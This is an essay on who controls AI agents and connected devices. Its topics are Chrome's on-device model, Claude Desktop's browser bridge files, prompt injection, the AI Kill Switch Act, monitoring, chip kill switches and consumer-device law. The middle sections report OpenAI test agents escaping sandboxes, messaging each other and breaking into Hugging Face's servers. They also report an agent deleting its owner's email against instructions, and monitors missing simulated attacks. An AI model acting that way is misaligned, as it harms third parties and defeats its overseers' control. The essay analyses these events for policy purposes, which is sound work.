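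Google replied in Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024 and that the model provides security features "without sending your data to the cloud". It said that since February 2026 it had been adding a setting that turns off and removes the model, after which Chrome would not download it again. The reporter could not find that setting in Chrome on his Mac. In August, Android Authority reported that users could turn off the feature in settings, and that installation needed about 20 GB of free space, though the model still took up about 4 GB. Administrators can also block the download through a policy that Chrome supports from version 147, according to Windows Report's *You Can Now Block Automatic AI Model Downloads in Edge and Chrome*.

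Google's privacy argument has merit, because a scam detector that runs on the computer doesn't need to send the page to Google. But Hanff points out that the "AI Mode" button in Chrome's address bar sends queries to Google's servers instead of using the local model, so a user who knows about the download could easily assume those queries stay on the computer. He later reported that Google had removed the words "without sending your data to Google servers" from the description of the setting. He infers that either the promise was inaccurate, Google was changing how the model works, or its lawyers were cautious. The change in wording doesn't establish which explanation is right, or that the model sent anyone's data anywhere.

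Hanff also argues that Google broke the European Union's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested. He says the exception doesn't apply because Chrome works without the model. Google could answer that people expect a browser to protect them from scams, though it would be harder to argue that they expect it to help them write. Hanff is a specialist, but this is his interpretation of the law, not a ruling.

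### Claude Desktop's browser files

Two weeks before the Chrome article, Hanff published a similar finding about Anthropic in That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*. He writes that he found a file he had never installed while looking through the settings of his Brave browser. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for Macs, had put it there.

The short text file tells the browser which extensions may start a particular program on the computer. It lists three extension IDs. Any of those extensions, if installed, may start a helper program that comes with Claude Desktop and runs outside the browser's sandbox, which normally limits what the browser can do to the rest of the computer. Anthropic's extension lets Claude operate the browser for the user. According to Anthropic's documentation for a related product, Claude shares the browser's login state, so it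 can use any site the user has signed in to.

On another Mac, Hanff found seven identical copies, one each for Chrome, Brave, Edge, Chromium, Arc, Vivaldi and Opera. Only Chrome and Brave were in the Mac's applications folder. Claude Desktop's log recorded 31 installations of the files, and Hanff concluded that the app rewrites them every time it starts, which would restore any the user deleted. Anthropic had signed the helper program and Apple had approved the app that contains it, so the operating system would not normally block it.

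Hanff acknowledges that the helper does nothing without one of the extensions, and he had installed none of them. He found no evidence that anyone had used the files to read his browsing. He objects that the app prepared access to other companies' browsers without telling him. If an attacker took over one of the three extensions, the app would already have set up part of the access they needed.

In *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs "spyware" on macOS* (2026), the security company Malwarebytes considered the word "spyware" unfair but agreed that the files give attackers more to aim at. It looked for a reply from Anthropic and had found none by April 22. Hanff wrote in a later post that Anthropic had not answered him either. He demanded that Anthropic remove the files within 72 hours and install them only for people who had chosen the browser extension. He believes the files break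 the ePrivacy Directive and Maltese criminal law, which again is his own legal opinion.

His proposed remedy seems reasonable whatever the law requires. People who want Claude to operate their browser need the file, and Claude Desktop could create it when they install the extension. Creating it in advance saves them a step but sets up access that other users didn't ask for. Anyone who installs a company's agent software has to trust the company with both the agent and anything else the program may change on their computer.

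### What it costs to run the model yourself

Running OpenClaw with an open-weight model avoids most of these problems, but it makes the agent less capable and less secure. The model has to fit on the owner's computer. The larger version of Gemini Nano has about 4 billion parameters, and Hanff estimates that Chrome installs the model only on computers with roughly 16 GB of memory or more. Model companies run far larger models on specialized chips in data centers. An owner can buy a more powerful computer to run a better open-weight model, but one that can run the largest models costs much more than a subscription.

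A small model would probably read the invitation for Ruth's trip correctly, but it would be more likely than a large one to make mistakes on an airline website with pop-up offers, or to book the wrong Friday. Ruth could limit the damage by approving the payment herself. She might reasonably keep a small model for sorting email and use a hosted one for bookings, which would give the model company her bookings but not her inbox.

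Security is harder because an agent can't reliably tell a user's instructions from text it happens to read. Someone could send Ruth an email with a hidden instruction to forward her latest bank statement, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. Simon Willison, a programmer cited by Krebs on Security, describes a "lethal trifecta" of private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent that reads email and books travel has all three, even when the model runs entirely on the user's own computer.

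Model companies can at least train and test their models against such attacks. When Anthropic launched its browser extension as a research preview in 2025, attackers' hidden instructions succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without Anthropic's defenses and 11.2 percent with them, according to figures Hanff quotes. These results are old and concern a browser agent rather than OpenClaw, but they show that defenses can halve the risk and still leave a lot of it. A company can also strengthen a hosted model's defenses for all its users at once. Someone who runs an open-weight model has to find and install a better version, like the owner of a car with a KARR unit, and then check that the agent still works.

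The owner also has to secure the agent software, whichever model it uses. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. Through a badly configured page, a stranger could read the agent's passwords and months of private messages, and change what the agent showed its owner. This would give the stranger more control over the agent than a model company normally has.

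James Wilson, a technology editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he wouldn't feel comfortable using such agents without isolating them. He suggests running the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, on a separate network with a firewall that restricts what goes in and out. He thinks many people skip this and install the agent directly on their laptops. Ruth's spare computer would give her some of that isolation, as long as she doesn't give the agent the passwords to her other devices and accounts.

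## Should AI agents have an off switch that someone else holds?

A faulty thermostat mostly harms the people whose house it heats. An AI agent can send email, spend money and run commands on distant computers, so its mistakes can hurt people who never chose to use it. It can also act against its owner's wishes, as OpenClaw did when it deleted Summer Yue's email. Ruth can reasonably argue that nobody else needs to be able to switch off her door lock. That argument is weaker for an agent, because if an agent attacks a company's servers, the company needs somebody to stop it and may not know who owns it.

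The companies behind each layer of an agent can already stop part of it. Several American lawmakers want to require an off switch, and some want the government to be able to order its use.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to solve hacking exercises inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. They found flaws in a service that supplied software packages and used it to reach the internet and leave each other messages. Some then searched other companies' systems for solutions to the exercises. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. No person had told them to attack the company.

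OpenAI could have stopped the tests much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Another team had seen some of the messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what the messages meant. OpenAI rebuilt the package service and resumed testing. It began stopping the runs on July 19, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

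The break-in is therefore weak evidence that AI companies lack an off switch, and much better evidence that a company can have one, see warning signs and still not use it.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The incident made the bill more urgent, but it can't have shaped the copy on Lieu's website, which has a drafting date of July 13, before the break-in became public.

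The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, such as through a programming interface or hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, $100 million pays for 10,000 chips running for about seven months. As computing gets cheaper, a system of the same size could fall below the threshold.

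The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after the law passed to write rules requiring these companies to be able to:

- stop the model from processing requests;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the department identifies as risky;
- shut the system down.

The risks that could justify a suspension include a serious incident, a violation of the law and a violation of the company's terms of service. Companies can already suspend people for violating their terms, as Google did with some OpenClaw users. The bill would add a federal department that can identify people who might break a private company's rules. The bill doesn't clearly let the department order such suspensions in ordinary times, but an emergency order may include any of the four actions. After a serious incident, the department could apparently make a company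 cut off users who had only violated its terms.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue emergency orders after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. First the Secretary must find that a "covered incident" has occurred, which can mean any of these:

- an AI system sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
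- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the clause about deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. Under a literal reading of the bill, an agent that deletes its owner's email against instructions might count as a loss of control if "operator", which the bill doesn't define, includes the owner. The bill requires the Secretary's response to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a whole model over deleted email, but the Secretary is the first to judge what is proportionate.

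A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which it must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the request fails if no decision comes. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court, so a company that did nothing wrong could be without its main product for weeks.

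Fines reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency rules, after notice and a chance for a hearing. The larger fine would ruin a company that just meets the $500 million yearly revenue threshold, since it takes in only about $1.4 million a day. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would lose about 15 percent of its daily revenue, and might choose to pay for a short time while it fought the order.

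### What the bill would miss

Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have applied to it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that covered incidents must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The break-in started during a test, and a model that OpenAI had not released carried out most of it.

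The government could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI had plainly lost control once the agents were inside another company's servers. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) also reports that only one of the two models was unreleased. Still, people use this incident to justify the bill, so the bill should cover it without an argument over definitions.

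Open-weight models are a larger gap. A developer that publishes a model's weights for download isn't offering it through an interface or a hosted service, and it may earn nothing from the copies. A cloud company that rents out access to the same model could be covered by the bill if it earned enough, but a copy on Ruth's spare computer would not be. Lieu said in an August interview that he concentrates on hosted models because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). That was a fair description of the summer's events, but OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

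The department could try to close the gap without Congress. It must update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system within 90 days and then every year, considering, among other factors, how a developer makes its weights available. But a wider definition wouldn't give developers control over copies that people have already downloaded. If the department required developers of open-weight models to be able to stop every copy, they would have to build a tether into the model or stop publishing weights. A tether would probably fail, because users who run the model with their own software can remove it.

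### Where the bill stands

In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus on November 18, wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress began in January. Otherwise, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

A similar attempt in the Senate failed in September. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a short bill requiring AI developers to let humans shut their systems down in an emergency, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. According to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Paul called it "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day and wanted hearings with people from the industry first. His objection was to the procedure, so it would carry less weight against a bill that had gone through a committee.

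The outlook may be better in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, notes that President Trump had threatened to veto Democratic bills, but that AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

### If the owner holds the switch

An owner is usually the first to suffer when a company wrongly disables an agent. The owner also has the best idea of what the agent is supposed to be doing, and can stop it without anyone's permission, as Ruth could by unplugging her spare computer.

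Companies that run many agents can buy an off switch for them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one, the "Agent Kill Switch" sold by Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can stop a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to work. This is a sensible design because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, though this is a seller's claim about its own product. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill by Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for similar controls, so that people can grant and revoke an agent's access.

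The Hugging Face break-in also showed why somebody might want an AI model that no company can restrict. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a commercial model, but the model's guardrails against hacking got in the way, so it switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued afterwards that AI safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". He wasn't discussing off switches, but a defender whose AI provider can cut it off during an attack doesn't have secure access. However, we don't know how many attackers the same guardrails have stopped.

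An off switch that only the owner holds works badly when the owner is misusing the agent. Someone who tells an agent to break into a hospital's computers won't switch it off, and OpenAI warns that people may deliberately use comparable models for attacks. Honest owners may also fail to stop an agent because they are asleep or don't know that it has started doing something it shouldn't. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argues that the government must therefore be able to shut systems down when they threaten national security.

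### If the developer holds the switch

The developer of a hosted model is in the best position to act quickly, because it can see suspicious behavior across many accounts and suspend one without interrupting the others. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports Lieu's bill, thinks developers who can stop their agents will also win customers in riskier fields.

OpenAI has tightened its procedures since the break-in. Automated monitors read the reasoning that its models write out as they work, and alert staff when a model seems to be doing something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Doubt now leads to a pause, the reverse of the situation staff faced in June. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without any human decision. That would be faster,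 but false alarms would stop legitimate work before anyone had checked them.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from studying the incident.

If an off switch is used only after a monitor raises an alarm, it won't stop the incidents the monitor misses. In tests reported with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring never caught 20 of them, caught 12 on some runs, and caught eight every time. Those attacks were designed to be hard to detect, so the results don't measure how many ordinary incidents the monitoring would miss.

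Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring to a shutdown law. He told NBC News that AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that prevents people from shutting them down, and that the debate shows "how nontechnical various people are". The break-in partly contradicts him, since OpenAI's agents did take over other people's computers. But OpenAI could still stop them. It lacked monitoring on those tests and a rule requiring staff to act. On that evidence, Gates seems right about what to fix first. Requiring a switch as well would add little cost for companies that host their own models, since most already have one. Any company without one would be too late if it started building it during an incident it couldn't otherwise stop.

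The main weakness of developer control is that developers have other interests. Stopping a test delays research and stopping a popular model loses money, while much of the harm from continuing may fall on people who aren't customers. A developer can also use its control for ordinary commercial reasons, as Anthropic did when it changed what OpenClaw users had to pay. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another supporter of the bill, says no law currently guarantees that the largest companies can shut down their models. DW notes that even with such a law, the government would depend on private companies to cooperate.

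Intruders could also misuse the switch. In Texas, someone used a borrowed password to disable more than 100 cars, and an intruder who controlled the switch for a hosted model could stop the work of millions of people. The bill requires companies to have a switch but doesn't require them to protect it from misuse. The department could at least recommend safeguards in the voluntary standards it must publish within 180 days.

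### If the state holds the switch

The state can act for people who have no contract with the developer, and it can overrule a company that has reasons to delay. It also answers to voters, who seem to favor requiring an off switch. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring developers to keep a shutdown capability. That figure doesn't show how many want the Secretary of Homeland Security to control it.

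On June 12, 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to switch off both models for all its customers to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

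The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor software flaws that were already known. This is Anthropic's account, and the government may have known more than it told the company. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls around July 1, still without explaining them. Customers had lost the models for almost three weeks, and nobody outside the government could judge whether the controls had prevented any harm.

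People on both sides can use this case. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) argues that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law", and that the government needs a clear process. The bill does offer more protection than the June order, because the Secretary would have to find that an incident had occurred, report to Congress and defend the order in court. But the bill probably wouldn't have authorized the June order, since a method for getting around safeguards isn't by itself a covered incident. It also leaves export controls in place, so a future government could use whichever power involved less scrutiny.

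Jeff Charles, a writer for the conservative site Townhall, went further in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026), warning that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That overstates the power, because the text sets conditions on its use. The more serious problem is that the Secretary decides whether an incident has occurred, chooses the response and rules on the first appeal. Requiring an independent panel to confirm or cancel an order within two or three days would answer much of this criticism without slowing the first response.

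TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that an order aimed at a model's developer would also hurt businesses that depend on the model. The bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and options such as moving an operation to a backup or an older version of the model. Companies would have to notify users as far as practicable, but the bill doesn't guarantee users advance notice.

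Each holder can deal with some failures and not others:

| What goes wrong | Owner | Developer | State, under H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted agent ignores its owner's instructions | Can stop it, if the owner notices in time | Can cut off the model | Might have the power, but would probably act too late |
| An owner uses a hosted agent to attack others | Has no wish to stop it | Can suspend the account | Could order a suspension if the attack counts as a covered incident |
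| A developer's own test agents break out | Has no access to them | Can stop the test | May have no power, because the bill excludes testing |
| A downloaded open-weight agent attacks others | Can unplug the computer | Can do nothing | Has no company to give orders to |

In the last case, the police can still seize the computer, if they can find it and it is in their country.

### Putting the switch in the chip

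An off switch built into hardware could in principle stop models that no company hosts. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid "operating license". When the license ran out, the chip would stop, whatever model it was running. As with the early starter-interrupt keypads, cutting the connection wouldn't prevent the shutdown. Versions of the technology already exist, according to Axios, but the think tank says they would need better protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them.

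Licensing chips is an imprecise way to stop an agent, because the same chips may be serving both a rogue agent and a hospital. Whoever issued the licenses would also gain power over every business and government that had bought the hardware, including foreign ones, which would give those buyers a strong reason to get their chips elsewhere.

A location check is milder than an off switch because a chip can report its location without having to accept a command to stop. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips sold abroad to have a way of verifying where they are, mainly to catch smuggling to countries such as China. Volokh's cost mechanism still applies, because once chips have a secure way to report to an authority, adding a license later becomes cheaper.

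In August 2025, David Reber, chief security officer of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, argued on the company's blog that a backdoor or kill switch in a chip would give hackers a weakness to exploit. He rejected the comparison with phones that can be found or wiped remotely, because those features are optional and the owner controls them. Nvidia has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can disable. But Reber's distinction is a good one, and it matches the difference between Apple's Activation Lock and the single key that worked on 2 million KARR units. His security argument is weaker against a disclosed location check that can't stop the chip.

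Either measure would apply mainly to the powerful chips in data centers. The small open-weight model on Ruth's spare computer would keep running, though it is much less capable of breaking into a company like Hugging Face.

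## Which rules could keep control with owners?

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep power over AI agents. Most rules that already apply to tethers instead limit what a company can do to a product after selling it. Each rule tends to cover only one of the four powers. For example, a German who buys a lock like Ruth's has a right to the data it records, but no right to keep opening it from the office.

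### Observing: the EU Data Act

Since September 12, 2025, the European Union's Data Act has let owners in the EU request the data that a connected product and its app generate, though it doesn't stop the company from observing the device. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Data Act September 2026 Deadline* (2026), a law firm's guide, companies must also design any product they put on the market after September 12, 2026 so that owners can get this data easily, securely and free of charge. Where relevant and feasible, owners must be able to access it directly, without having to ask. DIHK's *Data Act*, a notice from the German chambers of commerce, lists home appliances, wearables, vehicles and farm machines among the products affected.

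The owner of a smart lock can therefore get the record of who opened the door, and a farmer can show a combine's data to an independent mechanic. The data helps the mechanic find a fault but doesn't provide the software to fix it.

The company can also keep collecting data. It needs a contract with the user before it uses non-personal data, but tapping "I agree" can create that contract, and few people read the terms first. Other EU laws protect personal data, which would include most of a door lock's log.

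### Changing: security updates in the EU and the UK

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) addresses companies' power to change devices mostly by requiring them to use it. Makers of connected devices and commercial software will have to fix security flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Sorena, a company that sells compliance services, points out that products with a longer expected life need longer support, so a door lock should get more than five years.

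*Provide security updates throughout the support period*, a guide to the Act, explains that security fixes must be free and separate from new features. Ruth could then have installed the fixes and refused the new feature that made her lock start opening by itself after an overnight update. Makers will also have to let owners opt out of automatic security updates, and to show the date when support ends at the point of purchase.

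Buyers can't rely on most of this yet, because the Act became law in 2024 but its main duties apply only from December 2027. It also mainly covers security. A company could keep sending security fixes to Ruth's lock and still close the server that opens the door remotely, or start charging for remote access.

The United Kingdom's rules are weaker but already apply. Since April 2024, makers of most connected consumer products have had to publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. According to a summary quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 898* (2026), this information must be understandable to someone without technical knowledge and appear on any page where the maker sells the product. But the UK doesn't set how long the period must be, so a maker that promises one year of updates and provides them has complied.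 The rules also exempt most laptop and desktop computers.

### Refusing a service: when support ends

Legislators in California, New York and Massachusetts considered bills in 2026 that would make companies guarantee support until a stated date and tell buyers that date, but none has become law. All three would also restrict companies from moving the date earlier and require six months' notice before support ends, with a list of the features owners will lose.

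California's bill was weakened as it moved through the legislature. It originally required at least five years of support. The Civil Justice Association of California, a business group, objected that parts or suppliers may disappear years after a product's release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the five years with however long a consumer would reasonably expect, given the product's nature, price and advertising. The text on GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation, also lets a company shorten the support it promised if it goes bankrupt, or if it depends on an outside service that is no longer available on commercially reasonable terms. The state Senate had passed an earlier version 30 to 8, but an Assembly committee held the bill in August, and it died when the session ended.

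Businesses reasonably objected to a fixed minimum support period. Suppose supporting a device costs its maker $2 a year. A five-year minimum would add $10 to the cost of a $20 plug or a $1,000 refrigerator. The refrigerator's buyer would hardly notice, but some plugs would disappear from the market, including ones whose buyers would have accepted two years of support. Judging each product by reasonable expectations avoids this problem but leads to disputes about what is reasonable. Owners most need help when a maker goes bankrupt, but an exception for bankruptcy is hard to avoid because a law can't make a company without money run a server.

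The New York State Assembly's *Connected consumer product end of life disclosure act* (2026) would also have banned sales of a product during its last year of support. That would not have helped the late buyers of Belkin's plugs, since Belkin stopped selling at least one of them more than two years before the shutdown. The bill was still in the Senate's Rules Committee in June. The Senate's last session day of the year was June 4 (Lane, 2026, *NY sends repairability labeling bill to governor*).

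The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to consumer connected devices* (2026) goes furthest on enforcement. It would let owners sue for the cost of a replacement and for lost wages, whereas New York's bill relies on the state's general consumer law. A Senate version went to the Ways and Means committee in July, and in August a House committee recommended further study of the House version.

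None of the three bills requires support to be free. The ban on reducing the support period protects owners from an early shutdown but not from a higher price. Wink, for example, could have kept every promised date and still introduced its monthly fee.

### Disabling: starter-interrupt laws

Some American states limit how lenders may disable cars. A 2012 California law requires buy-here-pay-here dealers to tell the buyer in writing if a car has a starter-interrupt device. They must warn the buyer ten days before using it, or five days if the buyer pays weekly, and again at least 48 hours before. In an emergency, the buyer must be able to start a disabled car for at least 24 hours. Nevada and New Jersey also regulate the devices.

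The emergency start is the most valuable of these rules. It would help a parent who has to reach a hospital at two in the morning, and it does the lender little harm because the car stops again the next day. The warnings also give borrowers who owe nothing some time to object. But California's law doesn't seem to set a minimum number of days a payment must be late, so the warning period gives borrowers a grace period only if the dealer waits for a missed payment before sending a warning. The law also doesn't require an independent check of the debt, and it doesn't cover banks or other lenders.

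An owner whose device is wrongly disabled may find it hard to get compensation. Law professor Crootof (2019) argues that contract and tort law together protect companies that interfere with devices remotely. License terms limit what the company has to pay. Because the product is part object and part service, the usual implied warranties may not apply. If the contract mentioned remote interference, the owner may be unable to sue over the resulting injury. A rule that only requires companies to give notice of remote interference could make this worse, since a well-written warning also helps the company's defense.

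### The right to cut the tether

Hoofnagle and colleagues end *The Tethered Economy* with legal remedies, and Case Western Reserve University's account of the article lists four:

- Customers should be able to repair and repurpose their devices, which state repair laws and the Deere order now partly allow.
- Sellers might have to disclose how long a product is likely to last.
- Sellers should guarantee privacy and should not be able to threaten customers with exposing what they do in private. Ruth's lock company, for example, could not use its record of her visitors to settle a billing dispute.
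- Owners should be able to disconnect the tether.

The last remedy is the most ambitious, and none of the laws or bills above includes it. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest because it lets owners opt out of automatic updates, but an owner who does so stays connected to the company in every other way.

Cutting the tether can leave a device without security patches, and the risk depends on what the owner cuts. If Ruth takes her lock off the internet altogether, intruders can reach it only from nearby or through her home network, so a missing patch matters less. If she cuts only the link to the company and leaves the lock online, anyone who finds a new flaw can use it. Consumer Reports' *The Last Hurrah* calls devices like this zombies, and they endanger strangers as well as their owners.

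Consumer Reports recommends that companies ending support for a device send a final update with all the latest fixes, explain which features will stop working, and perhaps offer a single step that takes the device off the Wi-Fi. The same measures would suit an owner who wants to disconnect a device from its maker. Makers could also add a way to control the device from inside the home, as Bose did when it ended support for its SoundTouch speakers. A right to disconnect would be much more useful if makers had these duties. Makers would object that they would have to design a local mode for every product, even those whose buyers will never ask for one.

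An unlimited right to cut the connection would also harm some people who aren't careless. A lender that relies on a starter-interrupt device would lose it as soon as the borrower cut the connection, so it might refuse to lend. A thief could cut the connection of a stolen truck. The law could handle both cases by giving the right only to a verified owner whose loan is paid off.

Owners who leave the maker could also get updates from someone else. The 2024 letter from Consumer Reports and other groups asked the FTC to protect "adversarial interoperability", which includes tools that competitors or outsiders make to convert old devices to new uses. Section 1201 still makes some of these tools risky to distribute.

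### Moving an agent to another provider

Suppose Ruth lives in California and has used OpenAI's Dots for a year. The price goes up, and she wants to switch to another company's agent. Her old agent holds facts she has told it, a history of its tasks, rules such as "ask me before spending more than $100", and permission to use her email and her bank card.

The facts and the history are the easiest to get. California's privacy law entitles Ruth to a copy of her personal information, in a machine-readable form where feasible. The state's attorney general has said that this includes a company's inferences about her, such as a guess that she dislikes early flights. The company has 45 days to reply and can take another 45, although many companies offer a faster download. In the EU, the right to move personal data to a competitor covers what people provided, but generally not what the company inferred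 from it.

However, the law doesn't require the new company to accept the file or to understand it. Her spending rule may also no longer be enforced. If OpenAI's software enforced it and the new agent only reads it as text, the agent could fail to follow it. She should test the rule with a small limit before connecting her card.

Ruth can't transfer her old permissions to the new company. The one her email provider gave OpenAI should work only for OpenAI, because otherwise a thief who copied it could read her mail. She has to grant the new company its own permissions, check that its agent works, and then withdraw the old ones at her email provider and her bank. If she forgets to withdraw them, both companies can read her inbox. Once she has withdrawn them, she can ask OpenAI to delete her information, though the law lets companies keep some of it.

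The rules for devices help more with some layers of an agent than with others:

| Layer | Existing rule that helps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | EU security updates, from December 2027 | The maker can still block an agent program |
| Agent software | The same EU rule, for commercial programs | Most noncommercial open-source software; any right to keep a feature |
| Hosted model | EU rules on switching cloud services, possibly | Any duty to keep a model available or its price stable |
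| Memory | Privacy law in California and the EU | Any duty on a new provider to read the file |
| Accounts elsewhere | EU law lets licensed payment firms reach bank accounts with the customer's consent | Shops and airlines can refuse agents |

The entry for hosted models needs the most caution. Cuatrecasas' *Data Act becomes applicable* (2025), another law firm's guide, lists easier switching between data processing services among the Data Act's main features. Providers of these services, mostly cloud computing, can require at most two months' notice from a customer who leaves, and from January 2027 they can't charge for the switch. A hosted agent may count as such a service, but I expect a dispute over whether a consumer subscription does. The Act's access rules also cover virtual assistants, but only where they interact with a connected product. The rules might cover the record of an agent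 opening Ruth's door, but not the record of the same agent booking her flight.

If Ruth had used OpenClaw, she wouldn't have needed any of these laws to move her records, because they would already have been files on her own computer.

Making it easier to move personal data between companies also creates risks. A file that records a year of someone's life is a good target, and an intruder who got into Ruth's account for ten minutes could take it. The company could require a second confirmation and wait a day before releasing the file, but a company that wanted to keep customers from leaving could use the same precautions to delay them. The file also contains the addresses and schedules of Ruth's sister and babysitter, who never agreed to let either company hold them.

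### Outside helpers for consumers

Switching to a better agent helps little if shops and websites refuse to deal with it. A 2026 proposal in American legal scholarship would have the law support outside tools that act for consumers. In the 1930s Congress strengthened the unions that bargained for workers and regulated the professionals who served investors, but it protected consumers mainly by policing sellers. The proposal would keep that policing and add support for tools such as an AI agent that compares final prices across many shops, including fees that appear only at checkout, and buys the cheapest item.

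Sellers and platforms can easily stop such tools. An app called Block Party let Twitter users block everyone who had liked an abusive post, until Twitter ended the app's free access and the business failed. Amazon has used legal and technical barriers against outside shopping agents. The proposed law would therefore remove some of these barriers, for example by requiring large companies to share a customer's data with a tool the customer has chosen. It would also hold at least some of the tools to a higher standard than ordinary sellers, because people may trust a helper too much and can't easily judge its work.

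A shop has legitimate reasons to refuse automated visitors. They use its servers without looking at its advertising, and the shop may not be able to tell a customer's agent from a fraudster testing stolen cards. A right of access would have to let shops limit an agent's requests and demand proof that a real customer sent it. The harder problem is that a popular agent could become the new gatekeeper. If most people shopped through one company's agent, sellers would pay that company for its recommendations, and consumers would depend on that company instead.

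### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty could help keep control with owners. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, proposes requiring companies that hold people's data to act in those people's best interests. The duty would arise when a company invites a person's trust, the company controls that person's data and online experience, and the person exposes vulnerabilities in return. It would extend only as far as that exposure. The article is about privacy, but a company whose agent reads somebody's email and holds their bank card meets all three conditions.

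The duty would mainly forbid companies to design tools or use data in ways that conflict with the user's interests. Courts could presume that certain practices are disloyal unless the company proves otherwise. The duty would bar Ruth's agent from choosing a $390 flight over a better $310 one because the airline paid a commission. A provider that deliberately made her agent's memory hard to export would also have to justify doing so.

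The article anticipates objections that the duty is vague and could conflict with a company's other duties. It concedes that strict duties could be costly for companies with very many users, and considers applying a general duty only to large and powerful ones. Presumptions against specific practices would make the duty less vague, since companies would know in advance which conduct they had to justify.

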